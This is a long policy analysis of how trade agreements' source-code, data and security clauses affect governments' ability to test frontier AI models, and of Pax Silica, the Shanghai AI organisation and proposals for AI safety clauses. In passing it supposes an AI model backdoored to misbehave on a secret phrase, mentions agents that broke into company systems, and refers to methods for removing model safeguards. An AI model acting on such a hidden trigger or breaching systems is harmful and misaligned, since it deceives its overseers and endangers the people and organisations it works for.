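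But China isn't a party to the agreements that contain the best-known clauses. Irion (2022), in *Algorithms Off-limits?*, points out that the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States put the clause in their agreements although none of them is accused of forcing companies to hand over technology. They see it as a template for later negotiations with other countries, but in the meantime it also applies to their own regulators.

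### How did the wording change?

The Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2016, contained an early version of the clause. The United States withdrew the following year, and the remaining eleven countries kept the clause in the successor agreement, the CPTPP. The clause covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software for critical infrastructure, according to the text in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. A government can still order a company to change its code to comply with the law, but Irion notes that this doesn't include a right to see the code.

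The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, has a broader ban than the CPTPP's. It drops the mass-market limit and also covers any algorithm "expressed in" the source code. But it has an exception that the CPTPP lacks, which lets a regulator or court demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks (Global Affairs Canada, *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*).

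Later agreements have wider exceptions:

- **Australia–UAE (2024).** Any "government agency" can use the exception, according to DFAT's *Australia-UAE CEPA Chapter 12 Digital Trade*. That would include a safety institute with no regulatory powers.
- **EU–Singapore (2025).** Regulators, courts and conformity assessment bodies can demand code "either prior to or following" its sale, as the European Union's text puts it.
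- **UK–India (2025).** The ban applies even if the demand has nothing to do with market access. But regulators and designated conformity assessment bodies can demand code for an inspection or examination, and a footnote in the UK Government's text extends this to requirements that promote "algorithmic accountability".

Neither DEPA nor the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 agreement among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries, has a source-code clause. ASEAN's new digital agreement might have one, but its text isn't public.

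### Are model weights source code?

The source code rules in these treaties probably don't cover model weights. None of the treaties mentions weights or says exactly what source code is. Irion starts from the ordinary meaning, a program written in a programming language. Weights don't fit that meaning because they are only numbers, which a separate program has to read before the model can do anything. The fact that no human wrote them doesn't settle the matter, since Irion argues that machine-generated code can count as source code.

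Developers have a better argument for protecting model weights under the USMCA, which defines an algorithm broadly as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or producing a result. Weights arguably fit this definition because, together with the code, they determine the calculations that turn a question into an answer. However, the treaty protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and the weights are in a separate file. The argument is harder to make under the UK–India agreement, which excludes the expression of an algorithm "in any other form".

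The software industry also seems unsure whether the existing clause covers weights. In its comments on the USMCA, CCIA (2025) asked for a new AI annex that would stop the three governments from demanding weights as a condition for marketing an AI application. CCIA would have less reason to ask if the existing clause clearly prevented such demands. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a guide for companies that trade in North America, says the agreement does not expressly address weights.

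If this reading is right, the clauses protect source code but not the model's weights. The weights are probably more valuable to steal, because anyone who has them can run the model.

### One demand under three treaties

Suppose a safety institute orders a foreign developer to provide a new model's source code, weights and internal test records before release. If the developer instead agreed voluntarily, as developers do in Britain, no source-code clause would apply, because the government wouldn't have required anything.

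The clause doesn't cover test records in any of the three treaties below, because reports and scores aren't source code. The developer might still remove any code the records contain.

| | CPTPP: Japan and a Canadian developer | USMCA: Canada and an American developer | EU–Singapore: the EU and a Singaporean developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the clause cover the source code?** | Only if the model is mass-market software | Yes | Yes |
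| **Does it cover the weights?** | Probably not | Probably not, but "algorithm" leaves room to argue | Probably not |
| **Is there an exception for regulators?** | No general one | Yes, for a specific investigation, inspection or examination | Yes, before or after release |
| **What must the government show?** | That a general or security exception applies | That a regulator is examining this particular model, with safeguards against leaks | That it needs the code to check compliance with a law that has a legitimate aim, with safeguards |
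| **Could it get the source code?** | Uncertain | Probably for one model, but doubtful as a standing rule | Almost certainly |

The CPTPP doesn't define "mass-market". A chatbot with millions of customers probably qualifies, while a model built for one bank probably doesn't. As the campaign group Public Citizen notes, members can exempt specific measures from the clause if the other members agree. The CPTPP matters less for frontier AI than its size suggests, because the United States isn't a member. The clause would protect software owned by Cohere, which is Canadian, but not software owned by OpenAI's American company.

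Under the USMCA, the developer could first argue that Canada's safety institute isn't a "regulatory body", because it does research and has no regulatory powers. Canada could fix this by having a regulator make the demand and ask the institute for technical help.

The word "specific" is a bigger problem. An order to examine one named model, with reasons, fits the exception fairly well, but a rule that every developer must submit source code before every release fits it badly. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, published a commentary arguing that regulators can see code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. That reading seems too strict, since the treaty doesn't mention harm or complaints, and an inspection can happen before anything goes wrong. But the word "specific" must have some meaning, and no panel has interpreted it.

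**EU–Singapore.** The EU's position is much stronger. The AI Act already lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. The treaty allows such demands before release, and AI safety can be one of the aims that justify them. The EU would have to explain what it was checking and keep the code secure, but it wouldn't have to prove that no less intrusive method would work. The EU also has no source-code clause with the United States, so this kind of rule doesn't protect American developers from its demands.

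The USMCA's digital chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a government can avoid the clause for models it buys. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticises this exemption because governments can use it to get around binding rules. Canada could use it to help its safety institute, by refusing to buy a model unless the developer let the institute inspect it. This would give Canada no power over models it doesn't buy.

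### Can a regulator keep test logs in the country?

A regulator might want a developer to store its test logs on local servers, where the regulator can seize them quickly if something goes wrong. Trade agreements treat this demand quite differently from a demand for source code:

- **USMCA.** No government may make a company use local computing facilities as a condition for doing business. This article has no public-policy exception of its own, so Canada would need one of the treaty's general or security exceptions. A separate article allows limits on data leaving the country if they are "necessary to achieve a legitimate public policy objective", but that doesn't help with a demand for local servers.
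- **CPTPP.** A government can require local storage for a legitimate public policy objective. The rule must not be arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and must restrict companies no more than the objective requires.
- **EU–Singapore.** The test is similar, with the advantage that the treaty names safe AI as a possible objective.
- **UK–India.** The two governments made no binding promise on data flows. If one of them later makes such a promise in another trade agreement, it must discuss extending it to the other on request. For now, the digital chapter wouldn't stop Britain from requiring local storage.

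The simplest solution is for the regulator to ask for a copy of the logs and store it itself. The *UK-Australia Free Trade Agreement*, for example, exempts information that a government holds or processes from its rules on data flows, server locations and source code. The developer could keep its own logs wherever it liked. The regulator would need secure storage, but it would need that anyway for results about dangerous capabilities.

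### Why is "necessary" such a demanding word?

If a demand breaks a source-code or data rule and no specific exception applies, the government can try the treaty's general exceptions. Those that apply to digital trade in the USMCA come from Article XIV of GATS, the WTO's services agreement. The government has to pass three tests:

1. **The aim must be on the list.** The list includes public order, human life and health, and compliance with certain laws, such as those against fraud.
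2. **The measure must be "necessary" for that aim.** Judges weigh the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how much it restricts trade. They also compare it with less restrictive alternatives. If the other side suggests one, the government must show that it isn't realistic or wouldn't give as much protection.
3. **The government must apply the measure fairly.** It can't discriminate arbitrarily or use the measure as disguised protectionism.

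Suppose Canada suspects that someone has trained an American model to misbehave when given a secret phrase, and demands a copy of the model's training code. The United States replies that Canada could test the model through its ordinary interface. Canada could reasonably object that testers might send a million questions without including the phrase, while the training code and data might reveal it. The United States could then suggest that Canadian experts read the code at the developer's office. That would probably protect Canadians just as well, with less risk of a leak, so Canada would struggle to show that it needs its own copy.

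The third test is also hard to pass. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that American laws against online gambling were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it hadn't shown that it treated domestic and foreign companies alike in online betting on horse races.

Governments can agree in advance that a measure counts as necessary. In an annex to the USMCA's digital chapter, the three governments agreed that measures needed to fight online sex trafficking are "necessary to protect public morals", and they named an American law as an example. They could make a similar agreement about safety tests, but so far they haven't.

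### When can a government rely on national security?

The security exception in the WTO's main treaties is fairly narrow. It covers nuclear materials, military supplies, and action during war or another emergency in international relations. Bot Populi, an online magazine critical of large technology companies, calls it "extremely limited" and argues that governments need more freedom to regulate AI that people could use against critical infrastructure. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could judge for itself whether an emergency existed, rather than defer to the government claiming one.

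The CPTPP and the USMCA have broader security exceptions. They let a government take measures that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and they don't limit this to war or weapons. Canada could credibly argue that the exception covers testing whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The argument would be weaker for tests of safety in the narrower sense, such as whether a model gives dangerous medical advice by mistake.

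A government that relies heavily on the national security exception makes it easier for others to do the same. If Canada calls every AI test a matter of national security, it will have weaker grounds to object when the United States justifies a tariff the same way.

### Do the clauses deter audits?

Critics worry mainly about routine checks. The commentary in Policy Options compares the USMCA clause to a rule that would stop Canada's health ministry from inspecting drug factories. It calls for letting labour and consumer regulators audit certain kinds of AI system on a regular schedule, without first suspecting a breach. Two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Jan Schakowsky, made a similar argument in a July 2026 letter to the US Trade Representative (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They said the clause is far broader than companies need to prevent theft of their intellectual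 property, and asked for its removal.

Irion adds that copyright and trade-secret law already protect software. She also points out that auditors may depend on access to the interfaces through which outsiders query a model, and that these interfaces are written in source code. The clause seems unlikely to block this kind of testing, though, because a tester can query a model without seeing the interface's code.

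Defenders of the digital rules say the exceptions are enough. CCIA wrote that "no credible evidence has emerged" that the USMCA's digital rules would prevent reasonable changes to American law. ICPA's tracker, last updated in October 2026, listed no completed panel ruling on the digital chapter, so no panel had used the clause to strike down an AI audit.

This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because Canada has no binding AI law and so has had no compulsory audit for anyone to challenge. Any deterrent effect is also hard to measure, since a government that dropped a plan on legal advice might never say so. In *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, the trade lawyer Barry Appleton argues that Canada's plans to evaluate AI models are already in tension with the USMCA's rules on data flows and intellectual property.

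Governments can also withdraw a measure without losing a trade case. In June 2025, during trade negotiations with the United States, Canada announced that it would drop its tax on large digital companies, although no panel had ruled on it. If the United States objected to a Canadian testing rule, a threat of tariffs would probably matter more than the exact meaning of "specific".

The defenders are also right to worry about theft. Each government that collects a developer's code or weights creates another place from which someone can steal them. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises or deleting their copies afterwards, so it does not justify forbidding inspection. The UK–India agreement sensibly allows inspections but limits access to the people who need the code to do the job.

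On balance, the critics are right that a North American government would face a serious legal risk if it required every developer to submit source code before release. They are less convincing when they suggest that the clauses prevent governments from auditing AI at all, because testers can learn a great deal from the model itself and the developer's records.

### How has American policy changed?

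The United States did more than any other country to spread source-code clauses, but later stopped supporting them at the WTO. When Irion was writing in 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and others backed a clause in the electronic commerce negotiations, while China opposed it. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for proposals on source code, data flows and server location, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic debate about how to regulate technology companies. The USMCA's source-code clause remained in force.

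The second Trump administration has resumed using trade agreements against foreign digital rules. According to CCIA's comparison of ten recent American agreements, all ten partners promised not to discriminate against American digital services or products. The agreements don't explain what counts as discrimination. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) asks whether a harmful effect is enough or the government must have intended the harm.

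Trade rules could affect safety tests that apply only above a computing threshold. If Indonesia tested every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, most of the models tested might be American, even though the rule didn't mention nationality. Malaysia's agreement has a footnote confirming its right to regulate in the public interest, but Indonesia's doesn't.

These agreements also leave enforcement largely to the governments. A government that thinks its partner has broken a promise can act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". Indonesia might therefore face new tariffs without a panel deciding whether its test was discriminatory.

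The USMCA clause could still change. The United States declined to extend the agreement on 1 July 2026, though it stays in force until 2036, with annual reviews, according to DLA Piper's *US declines to extend the USMCA* (2026). CCIA's proposed annex would make a large difference. It would protect weights and commit the three governments to avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of computing power that put particular companies at a disadvantage. But it would also have them accept each other's conformity assessments and, where no standards exist yet, share the results of their testing and research, both of which safety institutes would welcome.

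The annex is an industry request. By mid-October, ICPA had found no formal government proposal on source code or weights. Canada suspended its trade talks with the United States in August, but comments on next year's review are due by 12 January 2027.

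## Why is it hard to run AI safety cooperation through trade agreements?

Better drafting could probably fix most of the source-code problem, but it would do less about the process governments use to make and run trade agreements, which suits tariffs much better than frontier models. Standalone bodies such as the Network avoid some of these difficulties, but they are voluntary, usually short of money, and easy for a new government to ignore.

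### Can a treaty keep up with the models?

Trade agreements can take years to negotiate, and AI can change a lot in that time. ASEAN's digital agreement took 38 months from the start of talks to signature, and Britain's agreement with India took 42. When ASEAN's talks began in September 2023, the leading AI products were chatbots. By the time ministers signed, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems.

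Ratification adds further delay. Suppose a treaty spells out a test for hacking ability, testers revise the test every six months, and each amendment to the treaty takes a year to ratify. Every version would be two revisions out of date when it took effect.

Some trade agreements are much quicker to negotiate. Britain and Singapore negotiated and signed their digital economy agreement in about eight months, and the three founders of DEPA took about thirteen. These small groups of countries already agreed on a lot and didn't have to negotiate over goods such as beef or cars. The countries also promised very little on AI, so their speed is weak evidence that governments could agree on AI testing requirements as fast.

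A better approach is to keep the treaty short and put the details that change often in an annex that a committee can amend. CETA's Joint Committee can already amend many of its annexes, though each side may need approval at home first. An annex would work well for a reporting template or a list of contacts, but parliaments are unlikely to let officials add a serious duty, such as compulsory testing before release, this way.

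Governments can set up standalone arrangements faster than trade agreements. The Network launched six months after the Seoul statement. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, grew from seven signatories in December 2025 to 24 in June 2026. But Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law blog, criticizes the EU for joining Pax Silica without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. Ratification is slow partly because it gives elected politicians a chance to object.

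Cooperation that starts quickly can also be slow to produce results. The Network published its first guide 20 months after its launch, and the guide doesn't cover agents.

### Trade officials don't test models

Few trade negotiators have tested an AI model. They may not realise, for example, that a promise to share test scores is of little use if it doesn't cover the prompts and settings behind them. They are also likely to reuse language from the last agreement, as Britain seems to have done with India.

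Go and colleagues recommend that governments involve specialists when they design trade agreements, such as environmental regulators for climate policy. The need for specialists has also come up outside trade agreements. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that both countries should send technical experts as well as senior officials to their AI talks, citing the 2024 meeting in Geneva, which stalled.

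This obstacle looks fairly easy to overcome, because a trade ministry can invite the country's AI safety institute to take part. Under CETA, medicines and product safety regulators did the detailed work, and trade officials mostly organised it.

The testers' time is harder to find. Singapore is a party to at least four trade agreements that cover AI. If each had an AI committee that required two testers for a week every year, Singapore would lose eight weeks of testing a year to meetings. One meeting for all four agreements would make more sense, but the other governments would have to accept it.

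Safety institutes have the expertise but usually lack authority. Their staff can agree with foreign colleagues on how to run a test, but they generally can't promise that their government will change a law, accept a foreign test result or fund next year's work.

### Could a trade committee keep a secret?

Trade committees tend to publish agendas and reports, and they consult companies and campaigners. This openness is useful for discussing subjects like sunscreen, but not for discussing a working method for removing a model's safeguards. The United States lets company representatives on its trade advisory committees see confidential negotiating texts. An AI developer with a representative on one of these committees could read a draft on how governments plan to test its models.

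A treaty can avoid much of this problem by requiring governments to share a finding without sending it through the trade committee. The committee would learn only that the exchange took place. Some agreements already have confidentiality rules, but these mainly protect commercial information.

The Network has much the same weakness. Its ten members, which range from Five Eyes governments to Kenya, have no common system of security clearances. Governments would probably have to share the most dangerous findings through intelligence channels however they shared the rest, so the need for secrecy isn't much of a reason to prefer the Network to a trade agreement.

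### Do the right countries have trade agreements?

Most frontier models come from the United States and China, which have no free trade agreement with each other. The United States doesn't have one with Britain or the EU either, only narrower deals on tariffs and some other subjects.

Apart from the United States, the Network covers eight trade jurisdictions, counting France as part of the EU. Four of them (Australia, Canada, Singapore and South Korea) have full free trade agreements with the United States, and Japan has a narrower agreement on digital trade. Cooperation that relied on full agreements would therefore include only half of these partners, and it would leave out Britain, whose institute has been among the most active in joint testing.

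Trade agreements include some countries that the Network does not. Chile and New Zealand belong to DEPA, which has an AI article, but are not members of the Network. China applied to join DEPA in 2021, and if the members admit it, the article will also cover a country with leading AI developers. But the article would still commit its members to very little, and the United States would still be outside DEPA.

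AI companies also can't become parties to a trade agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI could sign the Paris Declaration, but a trade agreement can apply to them only through laws that governments pass to carry it out.

### Trade law starts from a different question

A trade lawyer asks whether a safety test restricts trade more than necessary, while a safety institute asks whether it will catch a dangerous model. They often reach the same conclusion, since nobody benefits from a pointless test, but they can disagree about repeated testing.

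When two countries test the same AI model, a trade committee would probably treat the second test as duplication, though a safety institute might consider it a useful check. Suppose both countries test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Under mutual recognition, the second country accepts the first country's result and drops its own test, which saves the developer money but raises the chance of a miss from 4% to 20%. Real tests share many blind spots, so the true difference would be smaller.

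Trade agreements also have aims besides removing costs. Go and colleagues find that labour rights and environmental protection, for example, have become central to regulatory cooperation. Many environment chapters include a promise not to weaken environmental law to attract trade or investment, and governments could make the same promise about AI testing. The habits of the people who use trade law are therefore a bigger obstacle than its purpose.

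### Safety as a bargaining chip

Negotiators trade concessions across subjects, which can help or hurt safety cooperation. Here is a simplified case, with invented numbers for what each promise is worth:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| A shares its dangerous-capability findings | −2 | +5 |
| B cuts a tariff on A's exports | +3 | −1 |
| **Both together** | **+1** | **+4** |

Country A wouldn't share its findings for nothing, because sharing takes staff and creates a risk of leaks. It would share them in return for the tariff cut, and both countries would be better off. A partnership between two safety institutes can't arrange this kind of exchange, because the institutes don't set tariffs.

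Access to a market can also persuade developers to meet safety requirements. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* proposes a safety certificate for all AI models, including open Chinese ones. The United States could require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have the certificate before hosting them. China might then set up a similar scheme or rely on the American one. This requirement might work better than an appeal to China's goodwill, but it would also raise suspicions that Washington was protecting American developers, particularly if American models faced easier checks.

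A new government in country B can also undo the bargain. If it cares more about the tariff than about the findings, it can offer to give up the findings to restore the tariff. Cooperation on safety can also suffer in unrelated disputes, as it did when the United States suspended its technology memorandum with Britain.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid this linkage in talks between the United States and China. They recommend a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls, policy on open models, and Chinese access to American models. That seems right for two rivals. Canada and the EU trust each other more, so they could risk a little more linkage.

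### American pressure on other countries' digital rules

The US government has repeatedly used trade threats against foreign rules that affect American technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to digital taxes and to examine European and British regulation. That August he threatened new tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office warned that European companies could face fees or restrictions if the EU didn't change how it enforced its digital rules. The office named several possible targets, including the AI developer Mistral.

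Some governments have weakened or dropped digital policies after foreign objections. South Korea's competition regulator planned a law modelled on the EU's that would have imposed obligations on large online platforms in advance. After strong objections, particularly from the United States, it moved to a milder approach under existing competition law, acting only after a company has misbehaved, according to Go and colleagues. Canada similarly gave up its digital services tax.

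None of these disputes was about a safety test for frontier models, and Washington might object less to such a test. The White House wants developers to submit their own models for testing, and a foreign test for hacking ability would cost American companies far less than a tax on their revenue. But most of the models in any foreign test would probably be American. If Korea raised its maximum fine for breaking its AI law from about $20,000 to an amount a large developer would notice, Washington would probably complain.

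A trade agreement limits the tariffs a larger partner can charge, which should protect a small country from this kind of pressure, but the protection has been inconsistent. In 2025 the United States put new tariffs on goods from Canada and South Korea despite having trade agreements with both.

Cooperation outside trade agreements attracts less pressure when it only involves sharing methods, because no company loses a sale. However, it depends on access to American models, which the US government can cut off. A June 2026 Commerce Department order cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Read literally, that includes the staff of every foreign safety institute. A government that relied on voluntary access would have had no legal basis to ask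 for an exception.

### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

The United States and China have each built a group of countries around AI, and neither group is a trade agreement.

| | Date | Who has joined | What it covers | Role in safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pax Silica Declaration** | December 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU | Supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models | None |
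| **AI opportunity declaration** | June 2026 | 35 countries | Lighter regulation, investment and joint research on supply chains | None |
| **San Francisco Declaration** | November 2026 | Ten countries | Protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure | None announced |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | July 2026 | 29 countries, led by China | International cooperation on AI and its governance | None announced |

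The US State Department launched Pax Silica to make the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI less dependent on unreliable sources. The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* mention "excessive dependencies", dumping and practices that distort markets, but don't name China. The declaration's language is about as soft as that of the AI articles in trade agreements: the signatories "encourage efforts", "seek" and "endeavor". They list "frontier foundation models" among possible areas of cooperation and call trustworthy systems "essential", but say nothing about testing models.

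The 24 signatories of Pax Silica include seven of the Network's ten members. Canada and Kenya haven't signed, and France belongs only through the EU. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a way to strengthen supply chains and create openings for European business. But before the EU joined, France described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. The EU signed five weeks before the Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers, so it evidently sees no contradiction between joining Pax Silica and enforcing the Act.

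The **AI opportunity declaration** deals directly with regulation. Thirty-five countries signed it at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which appears to be the text they signed, is milder. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

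A government could sign this text and still require safety tests, but Washington can now quote it if one of the 35 proposes a strict testing law. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, The National reported. The dangers he mentioned were threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity.

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes two kinds of asset that the ten countries want to protect. The first is sensitive technology, including software and know-how, that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The second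 is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems.

Model weights would fit the first description well, so the declaration could become useful for AI security, in the sense of preventing theft. The governments proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience and another on "pro-innovation" policy. The second might oppose the first if a member wanted compulsory tests. Neither group seems to have a mandate to examine whether models behave safely.

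According to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign the Pax Silica declaration a week later. But on 25 November the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily still put the number of signatories at ten. It called them an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. Some people outside China have similar worries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions descriptions of Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the supply of chips.

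The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's project, a formal international organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them, and reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. China's partners come mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times.

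The organization's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China has also presented it as a way to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). For a country with no safety institute and few computers, that may be more attractive than anything the Network has offered. None of the founders that Xinhua names belongs to the Network.

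*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) calls the Shanghai organisation a rival governance body. Some countries have ties to both sides, though. Kazakhstan has signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Pax Silica Declaration. Indonesia is a founding member of the Shanghai organisation and has also promised, in a recent trade agreement with the United States, not to discriminate against American digital companies. If the organisation recommended a test that mostly affected American models, Indonesia might have to choose between following the recommendation and keeping that promise.

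Rivalry between countries makes it harder to cooperate through either trade agreements or a standalone body. Governments will be slow to put safety promises in a trade agreement if they think signing it means taking a side. A standalone body loses much of its value if half the world's leading developers are in a country that belongs to a different body. A sound way of measuring an AI model's hacking ability works equally well in Shanghai and London, so the best hope is probably for technical staff to use compatible methods even when their governments join different groups.

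### What trade agreements are good at

Trade agreements are harder to abandon than memoranda because governments ratify them. A party to the USMCA or the CPTPP has to give six months' notice before it leaves, while a government that has lost interest in a memorandum can just stop cooperating.

A trade agreement also creates committees that have to meet even if the current minister has little interest in the subject, which helps explain why the EU–Canada forum has outlasted the Trade and Technology Council.

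This advantage has limits. The USMCA's future has been in doubt since the United States declined to extend it in July 2026, and ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations, described its fate as "hanging" when the annual reviews began. If North American cooperation on AI safety depended on the USMCA, disputes over cars and dairy products could now disrupt it. An agreement can also remain in force while a particular promise in it has no practical effect, as is now true of most AI articles in trade agreements.

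A treaty can have legal force without being a trade agreement. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the Shanghai agreement as a treaty, and governments could write a treaty on AI testing that had nothing to do with tariffs. They would get legal force and regular meetings, but have less to offer reluctant countries in return for joining.

### What standalone bodies lack

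The Network's members can skip any exercise they don't like. The United States skipped the third one, which it had not committed to joining.

Funding is also uneven. Britain started its institute with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Members seem to pay for their own share of the Network's work, which may be one reason Singapore and Britain have done so much of it. A body with its own budget could have paid for Kenya to run tests in Kiswahili.

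Trade agreements rarely come with a budget, so they aren't an obvious way to fund AI safety cooperation. Supply-chain initiatives attract larger sums, at least on paper. In March 2026 the US State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, roughly seven times the size of the Alignment Project that Britain and its partners set up. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) couldn't establish from public records how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

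These weaknesses aren't inevitable. The Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree on standards for banks, has no treaty or enforcement power, but it has met since 1975 and countries around the world have put its standards into law. It has a permanent secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, and a series of failures and crises gave bank regulators powerful reasons to take part. The Network could copy the secretariat fairly cheaply, but its members would have to find their own reasons to take part, ideally before a disaster.

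### Would a new international agency work better?

Some people want a permanent AI agency, created by treaty and with its own experts. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he was open to one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A UN advisory body considered the idea in 2024 but didn't recommend an agency at that stage. It proposed smaller steps, including a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments, and in 2025 the UN agreed to set up both.

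An agency could, in theory, solve several of the problems above. It could employ testers under a single system of clearances, charge members a fee, and give small countries the results of tests they couldn't run themselves. It could also inspect developers if the treaty allowed.

An international AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would take a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA in December 1953, and its founding statute took effect about three and a half years later, in July 1957. That is slightly longer than ASEAN needed for its digital agreement.

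Inspecting AI models would also be harder than inspecting nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the copy fits on a few ordinary drives. An agency might have to monitor large data centres instead, which developers and governments would resist.

The main obstacle is political. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects central international control of AI. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion article, says the United States accepts voluntary coordination but resists binding limits from above. China speaks more warmly of global governance, and Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* reports that its July 2025 plan stressed collaboration and dialogue on standards.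 But China has based its own organisation in Shanghai, and the United States is very unlikely to join it.

An agency that included neither the United States nor China could still help its members test models already on their markets. It would need the developers' consent to examine unreleased American or Chinese models, as most safety institutes do today.

### Which tasks suit which route?

A government doesn't have to choose one route for everything. A reasonable division, given how each has worked so far, would be:

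| Task | Best route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Designing and revising tests** | Safety institutes, through the Network | The methods change too fast for a treaty |
| **Testing a model before release** | Agreements between institutes and the developer | Access depends on the developer's trust, unless a law requires it |
| **Sharing dangerous findings** | Intelligence channels or a small group with clearances | Trade committees and the Network are both too open |
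| **Emergency warnings** | A dedicated line with staff on duty at all hours | Committees meet too rarely |
| **Giving notice of new AI rules** | Trade agreements and the WTO | Governments already have procedures and duties for this |
| **Accepting foreign test results** | Both | Institutes can judge the tests, and a treaty can give the results legal effect |
| **Protecting the right to test** | Trade agreements | The parties can write the exception into the rules that cause the problem |
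| **Keeping talks going after an election** | Trade agreements, as a backstop | A treaty can require officials to meet |
| **Helping countries with few testers** | A standalone fund | Trade agreements rarely provide money |
| **Talks between the United States and China** | A separate dialogue | They have no free trade agreement, and linking safety to trade disputes would put it at risk |

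## What would a workable AI safety clause contain?

A workable clause would do what a partnership between safety institutes can't, such as set legal deadlines and protect a government's right to test, and would leave the science to the institutes. Several authors have proposed AI provisions for trade agreements, though most of these proposals have wider aims than safety.

### What have people proposed?

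Kushe and Mugdha's proposal comes closest to a safety clause. Besides a standing committee and timelines for making non-binding commitments binding, they want agreements to define terms such as "foundational model" and "high-risk AI system", and to include an annex that the committee can amend. The committee could also interpret the treaty and carry out joint audits. Governments would have to tell each other about AI safety incidents and possible cross-border risks.

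The audit power needs more thought, because Kushe and Mugdha don't say who would do the audits or whether a developer could refuse. Few governments would let foreign officials inspect a leading AI company at a committee's request. Both are lawyers writing in their own names. Their other requests include affordable access to computing power and notice of export controls on chips, which would mostly help countries that buy AI rather than build it.

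Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, proposes AI provisions that borrow from the WTO's agreement on food, animal and plant health. Governments would have to base their AI rules on a risk assessment and say which harms they had assessed. They would also base their rules on international standards, even where AI counts as a service, and recognise each other's AI audits. The G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers would become binding.

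Requiring governments to assess risks before they regulate could backfire. In 1998 the EU lost a WTO dispute over its ban on hormone-treated beef because it hadn't based the ban on a risk assessment. Governments often find out whether an AI model is dangerous by testing it, so a treaty shouldn't require proof of danger before the test. Meltzer wrote the paper for Brookings, which acknowledges funding from IBM and Google's charitable arm and lists Meta as a donor. Brookings says the conclusions are the author's own.

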